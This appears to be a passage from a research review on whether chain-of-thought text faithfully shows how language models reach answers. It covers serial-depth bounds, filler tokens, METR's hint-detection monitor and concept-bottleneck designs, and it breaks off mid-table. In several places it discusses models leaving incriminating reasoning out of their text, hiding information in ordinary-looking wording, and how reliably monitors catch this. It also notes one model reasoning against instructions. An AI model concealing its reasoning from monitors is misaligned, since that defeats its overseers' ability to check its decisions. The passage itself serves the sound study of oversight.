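One question uses the problem about James's sprints. The target sentence is "Each sprint is 60 meters." The correct choice is "Hmm, let me break this down step by step," even though another option is an earlier sentence that already gives the length of each sprint. Without the correct choice, the model instead starts a sentence about what it should find first.

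This example shows that the test measures the effect of deleting a sentence, not which facts the model used. Deleting the sentence about the sprints may have had no effect because the model could still get the same fact from the question, even if it had used the sentence when it was there. Deleting "let me break this down" may have changed only the order in which the model presented its reasoning, not the answer of 540. The three explanations for an unchanged answer also apply to an unchanged sentence.

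Levy and colleagues provide good evidence that people cannot predict the effects of deleting a sentence, at least on easy arithmetic. Their evidence that people misunderstand how the model reached its answer is weaker, because they did not test what the final answer depended on.

Nikankin and colleagues come closer to that question by testing whether the model could still reach the correct answer after losing a step. They asked Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro to judge from the text which steps the model could do without. Gemini was right no more than 60% of the time, while probes that read the original model's hidden states were right at least 80% of the time. The comparison somewhat favours the probes, because the researchers used the model's internal computations to label steps as important. They checked for this problem by repeating the test with other labels.

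## When a transformer cannot reach the answer without writing

Some problems take more steps than a model can complete in one forward pass. The model has to write something before it can answer them, because a late layer's result can return to an early layer only through a written token. This is the strongest reason to regard chain-of-thought text as a bottleneck.

Suppose a problem takes 100 steps, each needing the previous step's result, and a 26-layer model can do one step per layer (an invented simplification). One forward pass completes 26 steps. If the model writes down the result, the next pass can start from it at the first layer and complete steps 27 to 52. The model reaches the answer in four passes and has to write at least three intermediate results.

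The hidden states H cannot replace those written results, even though the model can attend to H when it answers, because doing so gives it more information but no additional layers. A later position can use a value from layer 20 only in layer 21 or above, where at most six layers remain.

*Chain of Thought Monitorability* concludes that on sufficiently difficult tasks a transformer must use its chain of thought as working memory, storing intermediate results there for later reasoning, and that people can by default understand what it writes. The architecture supports only the first claim, because whether the text stays readable depends on training. On easier tasks, a model may still tend to write out its reasoning, but the architecture does not require it to. The paper says it is unclear how much of the success of reading chains of thought so far comes from this tendency and how much from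 tasks that require writing.

### Counting the steps between readable tokens

Real layers perform many operations in sequence, so counting layers only crudely measures how much a model can do without writing. Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah (2026), in *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth*, propose a measure that does not depend on what counts as a layer. They treat a network as a circuit of simple operations, each of which either combines two numbers, such as by adding or multiplying them, or applies a function to one number. The depth of the circuit is the number of operations on its longest path from input to output. Operations that can run at the same time count as one step, so depth corresponds to the time the computation would take with unlimited processors.

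The example network has one input, two hidden layers of four units each, and one output. After each hidden layer, a function called ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero.

- **First hidden layer:** each unit multiplies the input by a weight (1 step) and applies ReLU (1 step), for a total of 2.
- **Second hidden layer:** each unit multiplies four values by weights (1 step), adds the four products (2 steps) and applies ReLU (1 step), for a total of 4.
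- **Output:** the network multiplies four values by weights (1 step) and adds the products (2 steps), for a total of 3.

Adding four numbers takes two steps because the network can add them in pairs and then add the two sums. In general, adding n numbers takes log₂ n steps, rounded up. The whole network has depth 2 + 4 + 3 = 9.

Those nine steps contain 47 operations. Widening each hidden layer from four units to eight would raise the number of operations to 159, but the depth only to 2 + 5 + 4 = 11. Width therefore adds much more parallel work than serial depth.

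Brown-Cohen and colleagues define a network's depth as the depth of the shallowest circuit that computes the same function. They exclude circuits of unreasonable size, because otherwise a huge table listing the output for every possible input could count as shallow. Finding the shallowest circuit is impractical, so they calculate the depth of one known circuit, which gives an upper bound on the network's depth.

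To apply this to a language model, they mark some points in the computation as readable. In an ordinary transformer, these are the tokens of the question and every token the model writes. Opaque serial depth is the depth of the deepest computation between readable points, which in a transformer is one forward pass. They calculated upper bounds for Gemma 3, a family of open models from Google, where n is the number of tokens in the context:

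| Model | Layers | Upper bound for n tokens | Upper bound at maximum length |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 1B | 26 | 4,370 + 8 · log₂ n | 4,490 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 34 | 6,036 + 10 · log₂ n | 6,206 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 48 | 8,482 + 16 · log₂ n | 8,754 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 62 | 11,322 + 20 · log₂ n | 11,662 |

In the 1B model, 22 layers attend only to the most recent 512 tokens, so their depth does not grow with the length of the text. Each of the other four layers sums over all n positions twice, once in the softmax and once when it averages the values. Those eight sums produce the term 8 · log₂ n, so doubling the length of the text adds only 8 steps. In the 27B model, it adds 20.

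Writing extends the computation much further. If the 27B model writes 1,000 tokens of reasoning, its longest chain of computation can run through 1,000 forward passes, or more than 11 million steps. But after a short question, the chain can run for at most about 11,500 steps without passing through a written token.

These figures are upper bounds on capacity, not measurements of what the models do. A shallower circuit might compute the same function, and a trained model may use only a fraction of its depth for any one line of reasoning. *Not All LLM Reasoning is Visible in the Chain-of-Thought* (Baherwani, Goldstein and Panda, 2026) reports that frontier models cannot multiply two five-digit numbers without writing out their reasoning. The school method needs only 25 single-digit products and some additions, far fewer steps than the bounds allow.

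The bounds also do not show that any particular task requires writing, because that would take a lower bound on the depth the task needs. Under widely believed conjectures, shallow circuits cannot solve some problems that computers can solve efficiently. These include a standard form of planning in which actions have partly random outcomes. But these results concern how the required depth grows with problem size, so a model may still solve small cases in one pass.

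A low opaque serial depth also does not guarantee an explanation. Brown-Cohen and colleagues give the example of a text diffusion model, which drafts a whole passage at once and then revises it repeatedly. If one draft contains "The answer is 8" and the next "The answer is 7", a reader can see that the model's best guess changed, but not why.

### How other designs compare

The measure lets us compare transformers with designs that pass information along without writing it. A recurrent network carries a vector from each token to the next, so its computation can extend across the whole text without passing through the words. In continuous latent reasoning, the model feeds its final hidden state back in as the next input instead of choosing a token. The growth rates below ignore constant factors. L is the number of layers, d is the number of entries in each hidden state, n is the number of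 tokens, and m is the number of unwritten reasoning steps.

| Design | Growth of opaque serial depth | Effect of doubling a long reasoning process |
|---|---|---|
| Transformer | L · (log n + log d) | Adds a few steps per layer |
| Recurrent network | (L + n) · log d | Nearly doubles the depth |
| Continuous latent reasoning | L · m · (log n + log d) | At least doubles the depth |

A transformer's attention can combine all earlier positions in a few steps, whereas a recurrent layer has to process them in order. The figure for continuous latent reasoning assumes that nobody can read the vectors the model feeds back. Brown-Cohen and colleagues leave this open, because researchers may be able to translate some of the vectors into words. If a model also stores unreadable vectors in a memory that persists between conversations, the number of layers and tokens no longer limits the depth.

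Brown-Cohen and colleagues also wrote software that calculates the bounds automatically, though its results for Gemma 3 are about 28% higher than their hand calculations. It gave a depth of 4,096 for a mixture-of-experts model, which uses only some of its weights for each token, and 11,268 for Gemma 3 12B. They infer that the mixture-of-experts design probably reduces depth. But part of the difference must come from the number of layers, since the mixture-of-experts model had 28 and Gemma had 48.

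### Limiting information and limiting serial work

A concept layer limits the information that reaches the label. In a concept-bottleneck model that classifies birds, the label predictor receives only the bird's concept values, however deep its network is. A transformer can read the whole question when it answers, but the serial work it can do without writing is limited to one forward pass between one token and the next.

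A model can need to write out part of its reasoning and still omit a factor that decides its answer. Suppose a model refuses loans to applicants from certain postcodes, and also checks whether each applicant can afford the loan. The affordability check takes a long calculation in which each month's balance depends on the last, so the model has to write out at least some of the figures. Recognising a postcode takes very little computation, so the model can do it in the same pass that produces the word "Refuse". Its text may then contain a page of arithmetic but not the postcode that decided the case. A model can just as easily use a hint in the prompt, such as "I think the answer is (A)", without writing anything about it.

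For problems too hard to solve in one pass, the serial argument supports the premise that the model computes its answer from the text. It doesn't establish that everything the answer takes from the question passes through the text. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* notes that even on a hard task, the model might write only innocent-looking reasoning and leave out the incriminating part. The paper argues that many of the most severe risks probably require difficult reasoning, especially those that involve planning ahead and avoiding detection, but that some dangerous actions will probably need little reasoning, particularly as people entrust AI systems with more high-stakes tasks.

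The argument also does not establish how much of the reasoning a reader will see. In the 100-step example, the model could write only the results of steps 26, 52 and 78. A reader would see those three results but not the 25 steps that led to each one.

Better performance with written steps does not by itself show that a model lacked depth. *When does Chain-of-Thought Help* (Wang, Dong and Lei, 2026) describes a statistical reason why writing can help. Its predictor learns from examples by counting which result follows which. If a problem applies the same rule five times, an example that shows every step provides five observations of that rule, while an example that shows only the final answer provides one observation of the combined effect. The predictor can therefore learn from fewer examples when they include the steps, although depth plays no part in the difference. This advantage can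 disappear if every step uses a different rule.

### What models can do across filler tokens

Filler tokens help separate the benefit of more positions from the benefit of writing meaningful text. Rows of dots did not help the model that Lanham and colleagues tested, but Pfau, Merrill and Bowman (2024) showed in *Let's Think Dot by Dot* that a transformer can learn to use them.

"Let's Think Dot by Dot" describes a small four-layer transformer trained to decide whether any three items in a list add up to a multiple of 10 in every digit position. In the list 01, 10, 73, 27, the last three items do, because their first digits add up to 1 + 7 + 2 = 10 and their second digits to 0 + 3 + 7 = 10. On lists of 12 three-digit items, the transformer reached 66% accuracy when it had to answer immediately, which was close to guessing, and 100% when it had dots between the question and the answer.

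Dots help on this task because the model can divide the work among them. It can add 01 and 10 at one dot, 01 and 73 at another, and so on for every pair. In the next layer, it can check at each dot whether a third item completes that dot's pair. It can then check at the answer's position whether there was a match at any dot. A list of 12 items has 66 pairs, but the model can process them in parallel, so it needs no more layers than for a list of four.

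Dots cannot support a long series of steps that each depend on the last, because no dot can send its result back to an early layer. In the theory that Pfau and colleagues draw on, adding dots makes the equivalent circuit wider but leaves its depth within a fixed limit. A long enough written chain lets a transformer exceed that limit and, for example, determine whether a path connects two points in a network of any size. By the Gemma 3 formula, adding 100 dots after a 200-token question would raise the bound for the 27B model by about 12 steps, or 0.1%, while 100 tokens of written reasoning could add more than a million serial steps.

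Learning to use dots was difficult. The transformer succeeded when half its training examples contained written solutions that divided the task into independent sums. When Pfau and colleagues trained it only on dots, with lists of 14 items, its accuracy stayed at about 71%. When they used written solutions in which later steps depended on earlier results, the transformer gained no benefit from dots.

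More recent models benefit from filler without any such training. *Reading Between the Dots* credits this finding to Ryan Greenblatt, who reported that 300 counting tokens raised Gemini 3 Pro's accuracy on questions linking three facts from 18% to 34%. In the paper's own tests, filler raised DeepSeek V3's accuracy on small systems of equations from 31% to 61%. These problems are short chains in which the answer depends on y, which depends on x, so the gain could look like extra serial depth.

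The hidden states suggest a different explanation, that the dots may help the model use its existing layers better without giving it more of them. With dots, DeepSeek V3 formed the intermediate values in the same layer order as when it answered immediately, but across more positions. When it wrote out its reasoning, each value appeared just before the position where the model wrote it. This comparison rests on a visual pattern from a single task, and the researchers do not claim it proves that the two methods of computation are distinct.

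Baherwani and colleagues tested filler on 13 frontier models. They gave each model ten solved examples and told it to answer without reasoning. In one condition, the numbers from 1 to 100 appeared between the question and the answer. The tasks included arithmetic with five to seven nested operations and multiplication of four-digit numbers, with 1,000 problems in each. The table shows accuracy without and with the filler for six of the models:

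| Model | Nested arithmetic | Four-digit multiplication |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 45.8% → 57.0% | 71.8% → 81.8% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 51.0% → 61.7% | 96.0% → 97.0% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 34.5% → 32.7% | 70.6% → 77.9% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 13.6% → 14.1% | 77.0% → 82.7% |
| GLM-5 | 11.9% → 13.4% | 42.2% → 39.2% |
| Qwen3-235B | 11.0% → 9.7% | 69.6% → 69.2% |

Baherwani and colleagues' summary reports gains of up to 13 percentage points from filler. Claude Opus 4.6 appears to gain 30 points on nested arithmetic, but that figure is unreliable because the model reasoned in words, against instructions, in about 90% of its outputs. The researchers discarded those outputs, which probably left the easier problems. Some models gained nothing on either task, and Qwen3-235B gained nothing on the arithmetic with any of 17 kinds of filler. Even where filler helped, the gains were small compared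 with those from ordinary written reasoning.

Baherwani and colleagues do not attribute the gains to extra computation alone, because inserting tokens also changes the positions of other tokens and the pattern of attention. The kind of filler also affected the results, whereas any filler of the same length should work about equally well if only the extra positions mattered. On multiplication, the kinds of filler that hurt Qwen3-235B the most without solved examples gave the best results with five or ten. Using animal names as filler cut another model's accuracy on multiplication from 90.6% to nearly zero, as the model produced very long outputs instead of short answers.

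An attention mask provided more direct evidence. Without solved examples, counting as filler raised Qwen3-235B's accuracy on multiplication from 57.3% to 60.9%. Accuracy was still 60.7% when the mask stopped the filler from attending to anything before it. The model could not have used the masked filler tokens to work on the question, so the gain must have had some other cause.

The results for Claude Opus 4.5 are more consistent with useful computation. Repeating the word "pause" after the question raised its multiplication score by 8.9 points, while repeating it before the question raised the score by only 1.6. Positions before the question cannot attend to it, so the model cannot use them to start solving it. Filler may therefore work in different ways in different models and settings.

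These experiments also show that the tasks requiring written reasoning differ between models. In 2023, Claude 2 and GPT-3.5 gained nothing from filler on common benchmarks. Several of the models that Baherwani and colleagues tested answered more than 90% of the four-digit multiplications without writing any steps. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* warns that as models become capable of more complex reasoning in their hidden states, fewer tasks will require them to write.

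### What the text contains when a model needs it

METR tested whether chains of thought become more informative when a model can use a clue only by writing. It argues for treating the text more as a scratchpad than as the model's account of its own reasoning. On this view, the text should be most informative when the model needs it for the behaviour in question.

METR began with three hints from the earlier experiments, including the one about a Stanford professor, and found them trivial for every model it tested. A model could understand each hint in a single forward pass, without needing to write about it.

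METR then wrote 131 clues of varying difficulty. One was an email exchange containing a puzzle about a donkey that bites 3 inches off a piece of pasta and leaves 8 inches. The reply explained that adding 4 to the solution would give the target answer, so the model had to work out that 8 + 3 + 4 = 15. To measure how much each model depended on writing to solve a clue, METR asked it to solve 100 variations of the clue immediately. If the model answered correctly no more than 1% of the time, METR counted the clue as requiring a chain of thought.

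Each clue came with a difficult math problem that the model had failed in all ten attempts without help. The answers were whole numbers rather than multiple-choice options, so a lucky guess was unlikely. A correct answer therefore indicated that the model had used the clue.

METR examined 21,272 runs in which the clue required a chain of thought. It found only three in which the model plausibly neither showed its main steps nor mentioned the clue, and even those may have been labelling errors. However, the models did not reliably mention the clue explicitly, even when it was complex.

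This difference fits the distinction between serial work and information. METR illustrates it with the clue "answer is 7 + 8 * 2" and an invented chain of thought in which the instruction to multiply 8 and 2 comes from a dream. The text then adds 7 to 16 to get 23. The model may need to write down the calculation but not its source, so a reader can follow the arithmetic but would be misled about where it came from.

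The architecture implies only that something about a difficult clue must appear in the tokens, but METR found that these models wrote the steps in words a reader could follow. Some failures without writing may not have come from a lack of depth. METR calls its measure a very rough proxy, since some clues may be hard because the model does not think of the right answer, rather than because checking it takes many steps.

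The prompts may also have made the models mention clues more often than usual, as METR acknowledges. Claude Sonnet 3.7 typically ignored clues, so METR used what it calls a rather unnatural prompt to make the models rely on them. METR also recruited people to write prompts that would make the models hide their reasoning, and reports that its results held up against modest efforts of this kind.

METR also used another model, OpenAI's o3, to detect whether a run had used a clue. METR gave the detector the mathematics problem, the reasoning and the answer, but not the clue. It correctly identified 99.3% of the runs that used a clue and 96.2% of those that did not. It caught 99% of the runs that used a clue even when the models could understand that clue without writing.

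A detector with these rates could still raise many false alarms if clue use were rare. If one run in 100 used a clue, the detector would correctly flag about 99 of every 10,000 runs and wrongly flag about 376, so only about one flag in five would be right.

The model does not need to write about trivial clues to use them, so that need cannot explain the high rate on those clues. A more likely explanation is that only the runs with clues involved problems the model could not solve. The detector may have relied on correct answers appearing without a valid derivation. That sign could be missing when the model uses a clue on a problem it could also solve without one, because the text might still contain a correct derivation.

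## What free text lacks without a fixed list of concepts

Even if a model computes its answer entirely from its written words, a reader can tell what the answer is based on only if the model uses those words the way the reader understands them. People can test this third premise on a concept-bottleneck model because its concepts come from a fixed list and annotators have recorded which concepts apply to which examples. A chain of thought has no such list or annotations.

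### One loan decision in two forms

Suppose a bank builds a concept-bottleneck model for loan applications. Its staff choose five yes/no concepts and label each one for several thousand past applications. For one of these applications, the model gives the following values and refuses the loan:

| Concept | Model's value | Staff label |
|---|---|---|
| Income covers the repayments | No | No |
| Same job for at least a year | Yes | Yes |
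| Missed a payment in the past two years | No | No |
| Debts exceed half of yearly income | Yes | No |
| Savings cover three months of expenses | No | No |

A reasoning model receives the same application. It writes, "She takes home £1,900 a month and pays £900 in rent. The repayments would leave her too little to live on." It also refuses the loan.

Before any application arrives, the bank knows which five things the first model's decision can depend on, provided the values do not leak other information. The reasoning model could mention anything in the application, and nobody can predict what it will mention.

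The staff labels show that the first model is wrong about this applicant's debts. The bank can calculate how often the model is right about each concept across thousands of applications. An auditor can also check the reasoning model's statements, for example by confirming that the rent is £900, and calculate what share of them are true. But to calculate what share of the relevant facts the model wrote down, the auditor would first need a list of those facts.

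A concept layer also records when something on its list is absent. The "No" for missed payments is a claim that the bank can check. The reasoning text does not mention missed payments, which could mean that the model looked for them and found none, never looked, or found one and refused the loan partly for that reason. A concept layer can also separate "no" from "not known." In *Interpreting Pretrained Language Models via Concept Bottlenecks* (2023), a concept such as "Food" in a restaurant review can be positive, negative or unknown.

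In a fixed list, each concept has its own position, so the bank can test the effect of a missed payment by changing one value. To make the same change in the reasoning text, someone has to write a new sentence and decide where to put it, and both the wording and the placement may affect the answer. Comparing decisions is also harder. To count how often the reasoning model refuses people for lack of money, the bank must decide whether "a stretched budget" and "too little to live on" are the same reason. Sorting phrases like this amounts to writing the list afterwards. *Simulating Concept Bottlenecks with Vision-Language Models* builds this step into the system by extracting concepts from the model's descriptions, which makes it possible to measure the concepts' accuracy.

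A fixed list can also leave out the most important fact. Suppose the applicant encloses a contract for a better-paid job that starts next month. The concept-bottleneck model has no concept for future income, so it must give her the same decision as anyone else with the same five values. The reasoning model can write that her new salary will cover the repayments and approve the loan.

Researchers who build concept lists are trying to reduce this problem. In *Towards Achieving Concept Completeness for Textual Concept Bottleneck Models*, Bhan, Choho and colleagues add important concepts one at a time until the list is complete. *Bayesian Concept Bottleneck Models with LLM Priors* searches a potentially infinite set of concepts, using a language model to judge which are plausible and detect them in the data.

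### How much a list and a text can hold

Each token of reasoning can hold up to 16.6 bits, so seven tokens can hold more than the 112 yes/no attributes in the bird data, which hold at most 112 bits. A thousand tokens can hold up to about 16,600 bits, or 148 times as much as the attributes.

The size of the input also matters. An uncompressed 224 by 224 pixel colour photograph takes up about 1.2 million bits, so a layer of 112 hard values has to discard nearly all of it. By contrast, 1,000 tokens of reasoning could repeat a 200-token question five times, so they don't have to discard any of it.

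A limit this loose excludes very little. A model could copy out the whole loan application, including the postcode, and then write "Refuse." The text would be complete in the sense of Jia and colleagues, because the question would add no information to it. But a reader would learn no more about why the model refused the loan than they would from the application.

Models learn to write from human text, so they rarely produce most of the possible sequences of tokens. *How does Chain of Thought decompose complex tasks?* (2026) reports that the number of plausible next tokens at any point is much smaller than the vocabulary. It also reports that Qwen3-32B was more confident when predicting the next token in worked solutions to GSM8K problems than in general text from WikiText.

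If four tokens were plausible at every position (an invented figure), a writer of ordinary-looking text would have two bits of choice per token, or 2,000 bits over 1,000 tokens. That is far below 16,600 bits but still 18 times the capacity of the bird list.

The main constraint on the bird model is the link between each value and a named attribute, rather than the number of bits. Annotators' labels make it possible to check this link. The closest equivalent in free text is the habit of using words in their ordinary sense.

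### Concept lists that language models write

Some designs keep a list but use a language model to write it, so experts don't have to choose concepts and annotate examples. *Language in a Bottle* (Yang, Panagopoulou et al., 2022) describes one such design, called LaBo. GPT-3, an early large language model, writes 500 sentences about each class of image. Software splits these into short phrases, such as "brown head with white stripes," removes class names and selects the same number of phrases for each class. The concept values are scores from CLIP, a model that measures how well a text matches an image, and a linear layer uses them to predict the class.

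Yang and colleagues compared LaBo with a linear classifier that used CLIP's image features directly. LaBo averaged 74.1% accuracy over 11 datasets and several amounts of training data, against 72.6% for the direct classifier. LaBo's advantage was largest with a single training image per class (63.4% against 51.7%). With all the training images, it was slightly less accurate than the direct classifier (85.7% against 87.4%).

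In LaBo, the list of concepts, each concept's position in it and the linear weights stay fixed after training. But nobody labels which photographs show a concept such as "brown head with white stripes", so there is no concept accuracy to report. People who rated the concepts found them largely understandable, visual and factual, but GPT-3, which generated them, could describe the wrong subject. For example, it described birds when asked about the flower called bird of paradise.

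LaBo's selection rule also weakens its explanations. Koh and colleagues kept only attributes that at least ten species shared, whereas LaBo favours phrases that match few classes. LaBo removes class names from its phrases, which rules out "is a crow" but not a phrase that happens to describe only crows. If such a phrase determines the label, CLIP has already mostly recognised the bird by matching the image to that phrase.

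*Interpretable-by-Design Text Understanding with Iteratively Generated Concept Bottleneck* (Ludan, Lyu and colleagues, 2023) applies a similar idea to text. In its Text Bottleneck Models, a language model finds a small set of concepts and gives every text a value for each one, chosen from a limited set. A linear layer then predicts the label from these values. The list of concepts and their possible values stay fixed.

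Measuring concepts this way is expensive. In *Concept Bottleneck Large Language Models*, Sun, Oikarinen and colleagues (2024) calculate that labelling 476 concepts in 560,000 encyclopedia entries would take more than 266 million queries. In their design, ChatGPT writes 208 to 476 concepts per dataset, and a cheaper model scores how similar each concept is to each text. A language model then learns to reproduce these scores in a concept layer, and a linear layer predicts the text's label from the concept layer's output.

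The table shows the percentage of texts that each method classified correctly. The second row is Sun and colleagues' imitation of Text Bottleneck Models and a related method. They used a smaller language model to label only 1,000 texts per dataset, so the row may understate the originals' accuracy.

| Method | Film reviews (SST2) | Business reviews (Yelp) | News topics (AG News) | Encyclopedia entries (DBpedia) |
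|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuned model | 94.6 | 97.8 | 95.1 | 99.2 |
| Concepts labelled by a language model | 92.7 | 95.3 | 89.7 | 98.4 |
| Sun and colleagues, uncorrected scores | 90.1 | 93.1 | 90.1 | 98.3 |
| Sun and colleagues, corrected scores | 94.1 | 98.1 | 94.5 | 99.3 |

Sun and colleagues write that their model significantly outperforms the imitation even without correction, but in their results the uncorrected model does worse on three of the four datasets. Much of the model's success therefore depends on the correction, which raises accuracy by about 3.5 percentage points on average.

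The correction changes what the concepts mean. ChatGPT proposes concepts for each class separately, and during training the correction sets a concept's score to zero for every text from another class. Suppose ChatGPT proposes "overpriced" for negative reviews. A positive review that complains about high prices would still get a zero for "overpriced." Because the training targets already contain part of the label, the unit learns something closer to "overpriced, in a negative review."

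Sun and colleagues also asked people whether the texts that activated a unit most strongly matched its concept, and their models scored well. But because the test covers only those texts, it cannot detect complaints about prices that fail to activate the unit for that concept.

This design also records absent concepts less clearly. Sun and colleagues replace all negative values with zero because a negative value could mean either that a concept is absent or that its opposite is present. Someone who reads a zero for "friendly staff" cannot tell whether the reviewer found the staff rude or didn't mention them.

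In *Chat-CBM* (He, Zhu and colleagues, 2025), a language model reads the concepts instead of writing them. The bird version keeps the 112 annotated attributes and an ordinary concept network. Each attribute with a value above 0.5 becomes a phrase, such as "wing color::black." An ordinary label predictor suggests several candidate species. A frozen Llama 3 70B then reads the phrases and some examples and chooses among the candidates. Species accuracy rose from 75.2% to 81.5%, while concept accuracy stayed at 96.5% because the concept network was the same.

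The prompt lists only the attributes a bird has, so a missing attribute is also informative. In one example, the model noted that a bird's attributes did not include a duck-like shape, which appeared in the examples for one of the candidate species. It could treat the omission as evidence because every bird's description came from the same 112 attributes.

That example concerns a crested auklet, a seabird, that the system first took for a rhinoceros auklet because the concept network had wrongly given it black eyes and a black bill. He and colleagues show three ways for a user to change the answer:

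- The user can correct the two wrong attributes.
- The user can mention the forward-arching feather on the bird's head, although the list has no such attribute.
- The user can tell the model to compare the whole set of attributes with the examples and not rely on one or two of them.

The added feather shows the advantage of an open vocabulary, but it has no annotations, so nobody can measure how reliably a system detects it. The instruction to compare whole sets changed the answer without changing any attribute, so the label depends on more than the concept values. We also no longer have a table of weights showing how much each attribute counted. The model writes an analysis before it answers, but that analysis is itself a chain of thought.

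*Caption Bottleneck Models* (2026) uses no fixed list of concepts. It treats phrases in an image's caption as the concepts, and its classifier takes only the caption as input.

### Internal features as a substitute for concept accuracy

If nobody can label the concepts in free text, researchers might look for concepts inside the model instead. In *From Concept Alignment to Causal Grounding*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested whether the concepts active after written reasoning also drive the answer. They treated each feature of a sparse autoencoder as a concept. A sparse autoencoder is a network that describes a hidden state as a combination of a few features from a large learned set, which contained about 16,000 features for the smallest Gemma model.

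They ran each model twice on the same question, once answering directly and once answering after a chain of thought. Both times, they recorded which features were active at the position of the answer. They then took the hidden state from the direct run, removed the features that were active in both runs, and measured how far the probability of the answer fell. If the probability of option B fell from 90% to 30%, the effect would be 0.6.

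The experiments used four sets of questions and five models with 1.7 billion to 9 billion parameters. Removing the shared features had a large effect, while removing the same number of other active features had almost none. Wang and colleagues got similar results when they removed the shared features after a chain of thought. Part of the computation behind the answer therefore seems to be the same whether or not the model writes out its reasoning.

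But the similarity between the two runs barely predicted the size of this effect. Among cases with above-median similarity, 54% had an above-median effect, compared with the 50% expected if the two were unrelated. Finding the same concepts in both runs is therefore weak evidence that they matter to the answer.

Wang and colleagues also compared features with the written reasoning in a few examples. In one, Gemma-2-9B answered a question about the decline of Chinese folk art, and the shared features included one for Chinese names in Roman letters and one for exam-style text with Chinese-to-English translations. Some shared features matched the content of the reasoning, but some features with a large effect did not appear in it, and some of what the model wrote matched none of the most active features.

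A sparse autoencoder provides some of what free text lacks. Its set of features is fixed, each feature has its own position, and a zero shows that a feature was inactive. But software names the features afterwards, by looking for what the texts that most activate each one have in common. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* points out that the usual test of these names checks only whether they predict when the feature is active. A name can pass this test by describing something that merely tends to occur alongside what the feature responds to.

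The test therefore cannot replace concept accuracy, which compares each value with an independently assigned label. Here nobody has labelled which concepts are present in a question, so a feature with the wrong name could still have a large effect on the answer. The measure also doesn't take into account what the words of the reasoning mean. If a model wrote "income is too low" whenever it saw certain postcodes, the same postcode feature could be active in both runs and score highly.

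Wang and colleagues also included only questions on which a model gave the same answer with and without reasoning. This prevents any accuracy gained through reasoning from affecting the comparison, but it excludes the cases where reasoning changed the answer, and the text is most likely to matter in those cases.

### Whether words keep their ordinary meaning

The main reason to expect words to keep their ordinary meanings is that language models learn by predicting human writing. "Income" tends to appear near words like "salary" and "taxes", and a model that used it to mean something else would predict the surrounding text less well. Brown-Cohen and colleagues call the result a natural-language prior. They expect people to be able to understand a model's intermediate text if training both directly rewarded the text for resembling human writing or looking good to people and had relatively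 weak other incentives.

Chains of thought from models trained only to imitate text and follow instructions meet both conditions. The vectors inside a transformer do not meet the first, because training never directly rewards them for resembling language. Reasoning models fall between these cases because they are also trained on rewards for completing tasks, which can favour any text that leads to a correct answer, whether or not people would understand it. Brown-Cohen and colleagues expect that this training shapes the text of current models much less than imitation does, but that expanding it substantially could make the text harder to understand.

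This is a judgment, not a measurement, of the relative strength of two kinds of training. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra is less monitorable than its predecessor, but does not name reward training as the cause.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues also acknowledge that a model trained on human text could in principle learn something that no person yet understands, because people write about experiments whose results depend on the laws of physics. They consider such effects unimportant in practice. They take the possibility that a model could be trained to hide information in ordinary-looking text more seriously, and expect that a deliberate attempt to do this would eventually succeed.

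Natural language autoencoders show that text can be fluent and useful without being accurate. In these systems, one copy of a language model describes a hidden state in English, and another tries to reconstruct the state from that description alone. Training rewards accurate reconstruction, and a penalty keeps the writing close to the model's original style. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* reports that the reconstructions capture about 60% to 80% of the variation between hidden states, but that the rate of invented details in the descriptions stays flat during training.

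The paper gives the example of a description in which a state is active on words like "sorry" and "unfortunately," and the model is deciding to soften bad news. The words alone may identify the state, so the reconstruction could be just as good if the claim about softening bad news were false. Truth does have some influence, since removing true claims about the input harmed reconstruction more than removing false ones, although the pattern was noisy. These descriptions, which are not chains of thought, show that a text may not need to be true even when its reader depends on it entirely.

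To test whether a model relies on something in its text that people cannot understand, Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest paraphrasing the reasoning, as Lanham and colleagues did, and checking whether performance drops. Unfamiliar wording could also cause a drop, so Brown-Cohen and colleagues' version first gives the model a little training on both original and paraphrased text.

The paraphrase test can detect information hidden in the exact choice of words, but not a sentence that the model consistently uses to mean something else. If a model writes "income is too low" for everyone from certain postcodes, paraphrasing it as "she earns too little" would lead to the same refusal. The bank could discover the problem by comparing the sentence with the applicants' incomes. But if the model wrote "she seems unreliable," the bank would first have to decide what counts as unreliable and label the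 applicants.

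## Changes to training and design that force the answer through the text

Developers can try to train or design a language model to work like a concept-bottleneck model. An ordinary model draws its answer A from p(A | Q, T), where Q is the question and T is the chain-of-thought text. The aim is to make it draw from p(A | T) instead. This requires removing the answer's access to both the question and the hidden states at the text's positions, because those states also depend on the question. Markovian training removes both. Other methods hide the question but keep the hidden states, or change only the training and leave the finished model's attention unchanged.

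### Answering from the text alone

Viteri, Lamparth and colleagues (2024), in *Markovian Transformers for Informative Language Modeling*, train a model to write text from which it can answer after losing access to the question. "Markovian" describes a process whose next step depends only on its current state, which here is the text T. The method dates from 2024, and the results below come from the 2026 version of the paper. Training repeats these steps:

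1. The model reads Q and writes T, up to a limit of 50 to 150 tokens depending on the task.
2. Software removes Q, along with the hidden states the model has computed so far.
3. The model reads T in a fresh forward pass and assigns a probability to the correct answer.
4. A frozen copy of the original model does the same with a text of its own, T′.
5. The reward is the gain over the frozen copy:

R = ln p(A | T) − ln p₀(A | T′)

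Here p₀ is the probability that the frozen copy assigns to the correct answer. If the trained model gives that answer a probability of 60% and the frozen copy gives it 20%, the reward is ln 3, or about 1.1.

Written words are discrete choices, so training cannot pass the error in the answer back through them as it can through a concept layer. Viteri and colleagues use reinforcement learning instead. The model writes several texts for the same question, and training makes the better ones more likely. The same network also reads the texts, so training adjusts it to answer better from them. A penalty discourages the model from writing text to which the frozen copy assigns low probability.

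In the published algorithm, the frozen baseline does not affect what the model learns. Each batch contains several texts for one question, and the algorithm subtracts the same baseline score from every reward before comparing each reward with the batch average. The subtraction does not change the comparison, so the baseline only measures progress.

Markovian training resembles Koh and colleagues' joint training because errors in the answer change the text. The penalty plays a similar role to λ, but it only keeps the text close to the original model's writing, and no annotator checks whether the sentences are true.

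The table gives accuracy for Llama 3.1 8B. The model in the last column was trained the same way, except that it could see the question when it answered.

| Questions | Before training | Answer from T only | Answer from Q and T |
|---|---|---|---|
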